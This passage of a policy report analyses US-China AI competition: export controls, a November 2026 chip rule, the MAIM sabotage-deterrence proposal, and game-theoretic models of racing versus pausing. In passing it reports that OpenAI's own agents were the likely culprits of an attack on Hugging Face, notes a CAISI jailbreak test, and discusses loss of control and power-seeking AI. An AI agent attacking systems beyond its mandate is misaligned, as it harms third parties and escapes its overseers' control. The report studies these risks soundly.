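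### The lead strategy

Under this strategy, the US government keeps the most advanced AI chips out of China, and American companies guard their models and methods against theft, which widens the US lead. American developers then use part of that lead time for safety work just before the most dangerous step, probably when AI systems take over AI research. If the work succeeds, the United States controls the most powerful AI and can set the terms on which other countries develop their own.

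Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought arms control around superintelligence would be unstable because breakout is too easy. If two states agreed to stop just short of automating AI research, whichever restarted first might have superintelligence before the other could respond, so each would have a reason to restart first. Nuclear arms control is more stable, because a state with thousands of warheads isn't left defenseless if its rival secretly builds a hundred more. Aschenbrenner preferred a lead long enough that the United States could give some of it up for safety.

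Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two imagined futures. In the good one, the US government has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match that year's best until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and military advantage. It also thinks a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and make governments reluctant to regulate.

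A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed sharing the lead among a coalition of democracies. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and staying out would become steadily less attractive. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. If it doesn't, he expects the coalition to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay outside.

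So even the lead strategy needs agreements with other governments, though not with China. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so Washington can't close it alone.

How much would China have to slow down for Anthropic's good scenario to come true? Measure the lead by the age of the American models that the best Chinese ones match, and let s be China's speed as a fraction of America's. Then

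future lead = present lead + (1 − s) × months elapsed

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that the US led China by about eight months. For that lead to grow to 12 months by May 2028, China would have to progress at five-sixths of the American speed. For it to grow to 24 months, China would have to progress at one-third of the American speed. The 12-month lead at the bottom of Anthropic's range looks within reach, but the 24-month lead at the top would require slowing China much more than export controls have so far.

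### What export controls have done

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC’s Access*.

The controls have hurt Chinese chip supply. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chinese executives say the chip shortage is holding them back, and one said there would be a "huge, really huge" impact if the restricted American chips were supplied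 to China.

Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within about nine months of American ones. Anthropic attributes this to leaks of American technology. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese companies also open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services and use the answers to train their own models.

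Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers, who are copying its product through distillation. The Huawei figure also understates the computing power available to Chinese developers, because it leaves out the chips they import, smuggle or rent.

Another possible explanation for the small gap is that Chinese engineers have learned to get by with fewer chips. Anthropic answers that companies discover better methods by running experiments, which also need chips, so the country with more chips should pull ahead in methods too. This argument is convincing about who makes the discoveries but less so about who benefits from them, since a follower can learn from published papers, former employees and the leader's products, and skip most of the failed experiments.

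If China stays close because of leaks, stopping them should widen the gap within a year or two. If it stays close because Chinese methods are good, or because methods spread too easily to contain, trying to stop leaks won't make much difference. A rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 should provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

### The November 2026 chip rule

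The rule targets rented chips. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But that wording didn't clearly cover a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that kept the chips and sold Chinese companies time on them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

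That same month, the Biden administration tried to address this with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains, the administration instead warned that training models for Chinese companies might support weapons programmes or military intelligence, and that foreign companies that did so could be put on a trade blacklist. Renting chips to Chinese companies remained common for the next year and a half.

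Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this can cover chips already in place if the data centre later starts renting them to such customers. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from then to get a licence.

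Press reports differ on how many chips 12 million units amounts to. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100s. Both are probably right, because Nvidia's newest chips do more than twice as much work as an H100. At the speed given earlier for an H100, 750 of them would take about five months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company could therefore train a respectable model while staying under the limit, but it would struggle to keep up with frontier models.

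The rule has several weaknesses. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so a friendlier policy towards China could loosen the limit without any change in the text. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. Smuggling was already illegal and continues anyway. In what is apparently a recent case, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

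The rule also doesn't directly address distillation or theft. It removes a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration had introduced but nobody had enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A spy who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities without needing the chips used to train it. Protecting the weights is now mostly up to the companies.

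### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A longer lead makes AI safer only if developers use the extra time, and there is little evidence from 2026 that they would. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause, but to make repairs after security failures, and the federal government hasn't asked anyone to slow down.

Even in Anthropic's good scenario, nobody seems to be spending it. American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". If developers were giving up a large part of their lead to work on safety, it would be shrinking, or at best holding steady. Anthropic does expect other benefits, such as less pressure to rush and more time for democracies to agree on rules. But the paper doesn't specify when American companies should slow down, or by how much. (In September Amodei did call on the industry to pace itself.)

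A lead over China also doesn't give any American company a lead over the others. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic compete with one another, and a company that stopped for six months would lose ground to the rest even if every Chinese developer were two years behind. The US could use its lead to slow down only if the government made all of them slow down together. The lead strategy therefore needs the kind of national rules that many of its supporters hope to avoid.

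The case that a US lead would reduce misuse is stronger. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so a longer lead would delay when criminals could download a given capability. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When CAISI tried a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures are about models that help bad users, so they are very little evidence of which country would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

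### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to make itself safer make another state less safe, and the second state responds in a way that leaves both worse off. The lead strategy could easily produce one. Washington restricts China's access to chips because it fears Chinese AI. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to keep China weak, so it puts more money into its own chips, steals more secrets and takes fewer precautions, which gives Washington more to fear.

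Chinese officials can read what American leaders hope to gain from a lead in AI. Amodei says a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Anthropic calls the future American advantage "overwhelming" and says it would deter aggression. Chinese planners would reasonably ask whether the US would also use it for other purposes.

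Solving alignment wouldn't make a US lead look any less dangerous to China. If the first superintelligence did exactly what the US government told it to, the risk of losing control of it would be gone, but the US could still use it to dominate China. American promises of good behaviour wouldn't be worth much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia wouldn't take comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

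Supporters of a US lead reply that China would keep competing even if the United States held back, since Beijing launched its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the export controls. That is true of chips, but the programmes are weaker evidence that China would race for superintelligence whatever the United States did, because a country can want its own chip industry for many other reasons.

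They also reply that a lead is the best route to a deal. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and Amodei's coalition is meant to become so attractive that other countries accept its conditions. A lead could let Washington offer chips in return for inspections. But a government two years ahead may see no reason to limit itself. The weaker side may also refuse terms that would make its inferiority permanent, especially if it doubts that the stronger side would keep its promises after winning. Washington and Beijing agreed to hold their new AI dialogue while Chinese models were less than a year behind, so modest talks don't require the lead that Anthropic hopes for.

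In the meantime, pursuing a lead and pursuing diplomacy can undermine each other. BIS issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it "economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understanding, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. On the same day, Trump suggested that, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

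### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If China would see an American superintelligence as a mortal threat, it might act before one exists. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They predicted that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into a permanent advantage.

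They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would respond to a threatening project in increasingly severe steps, known as an escalation ladder. They would begin with espionage to learn what the rival was doing, then use covert operations to degrade its training runs. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, they might then launch cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

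The threat of sabotage is supposed to hold states back without a treaty. A bid for superintelligence is very expensive and brings no benefit unless the state finishes it. A government that expects its rivals to disable the project before then has little reason to begin. States don't need to trust each other's promises, because each would be acting to protect itself. In principle, the threat restrains both sides equally, so neither can dominate, and it also slows the race towards systems nobody could control.

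Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the means to sabotage a rival's AI project already exist. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take so much time and effort that its owner would fall behind.

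Under MAD, a nuclear power strikes back after an attack, but under MAIM a state would act before its rival had done anything except build a computer system. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, therefore doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and instead compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison is also flawed, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

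### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, object that the threat of sabotage might not stop a determined government. The government would lose its project if it stopped voluntarily, so it would be no worse off if it carried on and a rival disabled the project, and it might succeed. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty discussed at the start of this report, makes a similar point.

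Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that won't be deterred. Its rivals could tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, which would encourage it to choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it still refused all negotiation, other states would know its intentions and could "consider sober next steps". The phrase is vague, but to answer Rehman's objection it has to mean something worse than losing the project, so the deterrent would then be the prospect of war.

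Critics also say that governments might not see the danger in time. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more powerful model. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states which can't observe each other's work could be surprised by a sudden advance. Rehman and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, attacking a project that is years from superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both dangers are real, but blame them on the race. They say that without MAIM, frightened states would still spy on each other and might still attack, with fewer rules about when.

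They are right that these problems don't begin with MAIM, but this defence compares MAIM only with an uncontrolled race. It doesn't show that threats of sabotage would be safer than an agreement that let inspectors into the data centres.

MAIM also depends on states being able to find the projects they would sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If algorithmic progress halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Its owner could spread those among several ordinary buildings, where a rival would struggle to find them all. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could replace it with something they could verify.

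### Where would the red line be?

A red line is the point at which a state will carry out its threat. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a red line requires that the other side know where it is, that both sides be able to tell when someone has crossed it, and that the threatening state have the means and the will to act. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute that produced the draft treaty, uses similar conditions from the study of deterrence and concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet them.

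Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

But companies are approaching this line gradually. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that frontier models were increasingly doing AI research themselves. A laboratory could keep a few people in charge on paper while the models did almost everything. Foreign spies would then have to judge from outside whether those people still mattered, which would be harder than confirming a nuclear explosion.

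Timing is a problem too. Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to detect it, debate what to do and act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are of months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, states could use the same monitoring to enforce an earlier red line, with a wider safety margin. Their reply is reasonable, but an earlier line would forbid more, so governments would find it harder to accept.

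They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the US power grid. This shows that vague threats can work when the forbidden act is extreme and nobody does it by accident. AI research is different, because companies do it every day for commercial reasons. If a rival kept its red line vague, a government might not know that one of its own laboratories had crossed it.

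### Sabotage could start a war

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that most past sabotage took place in wartime. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so threatening to stop it is self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they come to understand the stakes. Perhaps they will, but a missile strike on a data centre would also harm the workers and economy of an American or Chinese city, and the targeted government may retaliate before anyone has settled what counts as self-defence.

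The events of 2026 suggest that the threat of sabotage could also lead to war by mistake. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed a week to identify its own agents as the likely culprits. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, meaning proof of who carried out an attack, because a state that fears sabotage will be cautious whoever is behind it. They may be right about deterrence, but attribution matters a lot for avoiding war. If everyone expects sabotage, a rogue agent or an ordinary software fault in a Chinese data centre could look like an American operation, and Beijing might respond to an attack that Washington never ordered.

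*Against racing to AGI* regards escalation as a serious drawback of deterrence, though it notes that the same risk grows in a race without deterrence. It also argues that deterrence could reduce the risk of losing control of AI by slowing development and leaving more time for technical safety work, but would increase that risk if the contest pushed states towards AI systems with a stronger tendency to seek power.

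### Deterrence and agreement

Washington would have trouble pursuing a lead and MAIM together. A lead depends on guarding American models and data centres against Chinese spies, and much of that security would also keep out saboteurs. But MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, requires each side's projects to remain visible and vulnerable to the other, and they advise states against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A lead of 12 to 24 months, if it seemed likely to end in superintelligence, would also create the situation in which they expect other powers to attack.

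MAIM could exist without any agreement, but that would be its most dangerous form because each side would have to guess what the other would tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal version needs no new treaty, while "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They recommend talks among several states to clarify red lines, and measures such as data centre inspections and chips that report their location. If the United States and China agreed on the red lines and how to check compliance, they would have a bilateral agreement, even if they didn't call it a treaty.

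Such an agreement might be easier to reach than one that rested on trust. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and the threat of sabotage would give them a way to stop them. It might also push a reluctant government to open its data centres to inspectors rather than risk a rival attacking them. But if Washington and Beijing could agree on limits and check that both were keeping to them, they would have little reason to resort to sabotage.

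## Would both governments gain by stopping together?

Washington and Beijing will accept limits and inspectors only if each expects to do better by stopping than by continuing. That depends mainly on how dangerous each government believes superintelligence to be. Many people assume that neither would expect to gain from stopping, because whichever stopped first would let the other win. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to test that assumption.

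### When caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that much of the later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

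score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because any disaster comes from the winner's AI.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

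The easiest case to follow is the one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ and has chosen safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly what it could then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ / e

The leader can be that safe without losing the race, but no safer. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it will be 30% safe, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would raise its safety to 60%, as would doubling its lead. People who want the United States to get further ahead for the sake of safety are therefore pursuing only one of two ways to make the leader safer.

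The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with capabilities between 0 and 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

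Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that takes big chances is then less likely to win. If skill counts for almost nothing, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

In the model, teams are surprisingly safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But these teams have no agreement, so they can use information only to compete. The result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to arms control, even though inspectors would tell each side how far the other had got. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

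The model simplifies by assuming that all the teams dislike one another equally and that they settle on their precautions at once instead of adjusting them over years. More importantly for the United States and China, it assumes that no team can decide not to build the AI, and that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, though most people would say that human extinction is much worse than losing to China or America.

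### An illustration with two governments

In a model with illustrative payoffs, two governments can each race towards superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If one wins safely, it gets +10 and the other gets −10. If there is a catastrophe, both get −100. The chance of catastrophe is *a* if only one races and *b* if both do. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

A government racing against one that has stopped can expect

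10(1 − a) − 100a = 10 − 110a

This is better than 0 if a is under 1/11, or about 9%. If the rival is racing, a government that also races can expect −100b, because its equal chances of winning and losing cancel out. By stopping it can expect

−10(1 − a) − 100a = −10 − 90a

so racing is better if b is under 0.1 + 0.9a. Here are three sets of beliefs about the risk:

| Believed risk | Race alone | Both race | Stop alone | Both stop |
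|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 5%, b = 10% | +4.5 | −10 | −14.5 | 0 |
| a = 15%, b = 20% | −6.5 | −20 | −23.5 | 0 |
| a = 15%, b = 30% | −6.5 | −30 | −23.5 | 0 |

In every row, both governments do better if they stop together than if they race, but what it would take to get them to stop differs from row to row.

At 5% and 10%, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −10 instead of the 0 they would get by both stopping. Promises won't help without enforcement, because each side would gain 4.5 by breaking its promise while the other kept to it. The threat to resume racing might be enough if the cheated side found out early enough to catch up. A government that cheated would then get 4.5 if it went undetected and −10 if it was caught, so it would expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection passed about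 31%.

At 15% and 20%, they are in a trust dilemma. Neither wants to race alone, since even winning isn't worth the danger, but each would rather race than stand by while the other does. Each will stop if it is confident enough that the other will too, and in this example it needs to be only 35% confident. That threshold is sensitive to the two percentages, and with a at 10% and b at 15% it rises to 80%.

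At 15% and 30%, a second racer adds so much danger that each government does better by stopping, whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement in order to stop. Each may still badly want one, because its expected payoff is −23.5 if it stops and its rival doesn't.

In an in-between case, with a at 5% and b at 20%, each government wants to race only if the other stops. This is the game of chicken. Each side tries to look so committed to racing that the other gives way, and the danger is that both commit and neither stops.

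So the need for an agreement depends on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is, and on how much worse it thinks a catastrophe would be than losing. If a catastrophe scored −1,000 instead of −100, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 1% instead of 9%. The physicist Arthur Compton also thought catastrophe was much worse than losing. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A government might instead think that being at China's mercy, or America's, was just as bad as extinction. Losing would then score −100 instead of −10, and racing would always be better than stopping alone, however high the government thought the risk was.

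Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get similar results from a more elaborate model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two states can each pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the conditions, both states race, both pause if they trust each other, or both pause even without trust. Only when one state is ahead can a fourth outcome occur, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the follower races because it has a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings less of an advantage, or if the states are unsure that anyone can build superintelligence.

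### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. They accept the assumptions of people who want to race and show that those assumptions lead to a different conclusion.

They say a race makes sense only if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. The leap in capability would also have to be very sudden, or rivals would keep up or step in. A sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a nuclear-armed rival that saw it coming might attack first. Even if the makers kept control and no rival attacked, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens and could use it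 to overthrow a democracy. In the example above, whatever makes the prize bigger also makes a and b bigger, and the prize may be smaller than it looks. If winning were worth only +2 to a country that might lose its freedom in the process, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 2%.

Katzke and Futerman give their own illustrative payoffs: 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table matches their text only if the second state's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, and why they expect little need for enforcement.

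The reasoning is sound if the two states are in a trust dilemma, but the paper doesn't show that they are. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and says only that both states would prefer not to build superintelligence if the combined risk of war, loss of control and political upheaval were "non-negligible". A 5% risk is not negligible, but in the worked example it still leaves the two states in a prisoner's dilemma. For them to be in a trust dilemma, the combined risk would have to pass some threshold, and both governments would have to believe that it did.

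In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, despite a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity. It would hold back if an agreement could cut the chance of China building one to under 10%.

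If the governments misjudged which game they were in, they might build strong enforcement into an agreement that needed only assurance, which would waste some money and goodwill. They might instead rely on assurance when they needed enforcement, and then each would have a reason to cheat from the first day.

### Should close rivals race less?

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 gave the United States a reason to cooperate with China. R1 matched recent American models, and many people in Washington concluded instead that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may as well run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel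 the race if they can, because each has a good chance of dying.

They also argue that a lead in AI may become more valuable with every step, since better AI helps to produce better AI. Economists say a contest like this has momentum, and effort in it is rewarded most when one side is already well ahead. Near a tie, extra effort gains little, and the other side can cancel it out by matching it.

Both models described above support the opposite conclusion. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes no precautions if its rivals know it has no lead. Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to change who wins.

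The two sides of this debate are partly answering different questions, as the worked example shows. With a at 3% and b at 5%, level rivals can each expect −5 from a race, so both would prefer to cancel it. If one has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect +2.6 and will refuse to stop. Goldstein and Salib are right that close rivals have more reason to make a deal. Without a deal, however, a government that is level with its rival and expects it to race can improve its prospects from −12.7 to −5 by racing too, while a government that is far behind gains almost nothing (−12.7 to −12.6). Catching up therefore gives the follower a stronger reason to race until both governments sign. Goldstein and Salib do say that their argument applies while cooperation remains possible, and they propose a joint laboratory to provide that cooperation.

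Their point about momentum is less certain. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a small early lead could grow into a large one, so the first few steps would be very valuable. The follower could match those steps only if it had time.

### Would each state stop by itself?

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks self-interest, rather than an agreement, would hold the two governments back. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) attacks the strategy of winning through a coalition of democracies, which Amodei favours. The winner of an arms race, he writes, ends up better off than the loser. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one builds it, since developers will probably learn to build it before anyone learns to control it.

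If so, neither government needs a promise from the other. The United States and China each test drugs and aircraft for their own benefit, and Tegmark wants each to set safety standards for AI for the same reason. Companies could sell any system they could show to be controllable, but they couldn't build one that nobody knew how to control. He expects the controllable systems to deliver nearly all of the benefits people hope for. Once both governments had set such standards, they would share an interest in pressing everyone else to follow.

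Others doubt this and think each government would pause if and only if it could confirm that the other had paused. The obvious reply is that a leader who really believed superintelligence would kill everyone wouldn't build it, whatever China did. The two sides disagree about which row of the table describes the world. People who think a second country in the race would add a lot of danger expect governments to stop on their own, while people who think it would add only a little expect them to insist on confirmation that the other has paused.

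Stopping alone also protects a country less than the argument may suggest. Suppose a government puts a at 90% and b at 95%. Racing gives it −95, and stopping while its rival races gives it −91. It should stop, but its main interest is in getting its rival to stop. A reader asked Tegmark what he would recommend if China were rushing ahead with worse safety plans than America's, and suggested that the choice would be between trying to build superintelligence first and hoping that China changed its mind. On Tegmark's assumptions, building it first would achieve nothing, so the remaining options are persuasion, bargaining and the threat of sabotage.

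Neither government has stopped, which also counts against the self-interest argument as a prediction. Its supporters say that leaders don't yet understand the danger. They may be right, but then the plan depends on changing leaders' minds in both countries.

### If the two sides disagree about the risk

The analysis so far has assumed that both governments hold the same beliefs, but they may disagree as much as experts do. Of the experts quoted at the start of this report, some gave figures below the 9% at which a prisoner's dilemma turned into a trust dilemma, and others gave figures above it.

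Suppose Washington holds the beliefs in the third row of the table and Beijing those in the first. Washington will stop whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, expects to gain 4.5 by racing alone. Washington is more frightened and needs an agreement more, but it can't credibly threaten to race if it doesn't get one. It could still offer concessions on tariffs or chips. Washington values a Chinese halt at 23.5, and Beijing would want only a little more than 4.5 in return, so such a deal might satisfy both. The roles could just as easily be reversed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he puts the risk low or the prize very high.

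The governments may also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals may each believe they have good odds. If both think they have a 75% chance of winning, racing will look better to at least one of them than it really is.

Roussel and colleagues think that growing fear of losing control is widening the room for a pause, though they accept that the room is still small. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But scientists and voters don't decide what a government will do in a race. Warnings from one government won't do much to persuade the other either, because each would benefit from scaring the other into stopping. Evidence that both governments can check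 for themselves, such as a serious accident or a repeatable experiment, would probably do more to bring their beliefs together.

### Companies, and what they earn on the way

Companies train frontier models, not governments. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for the year at $650 billion. A company's incentives differ from a state's because its shareholders would keep much of the reward for winning, while everyone on Earth would share the harm from a catastrophe. Companies also have rivals at home, so the United States and China look more like ten or more teams than two. Demis Hassabis's willingness to pause if others did is what one would expect of a player in a trust dilemma. Stopping would therefore require national rules that bind every company at once, as the lead strategy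 would.

The worked example also counts gains only at the end, whereas companies and countries gain from each new model along the way. Suppose racing brings a side an extra 10 in sales, growth and military uses before anyone reaches superintelligence, and a side that stops gives that up. Then the second and third rows of the table both become prisoner's dilemmas, and in the first row the two governments no longer gain by stopping together. Large intermediate gains are therefore a serious objection to the claim that a halt would leave both sides better off, and they make enforcement necessary at levels of risk where assurance would otherwise be enough.

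How much each government would give up depends on what the agreement forbids. Katzke and Futerman want to limit only projects aimed at superintelligence, which they expect can be distinguished from most civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies now sell versions of the models they use to speed up their own research. A limit strict enough to prevent superintelligence might therefore also block profitable products.

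Winning the AI race may bring a country less than it expects, however. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer or cripple its rival, because otherwise the lead would erode. OpenAI revealed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those depend on factories and know-how that are harder to copy.

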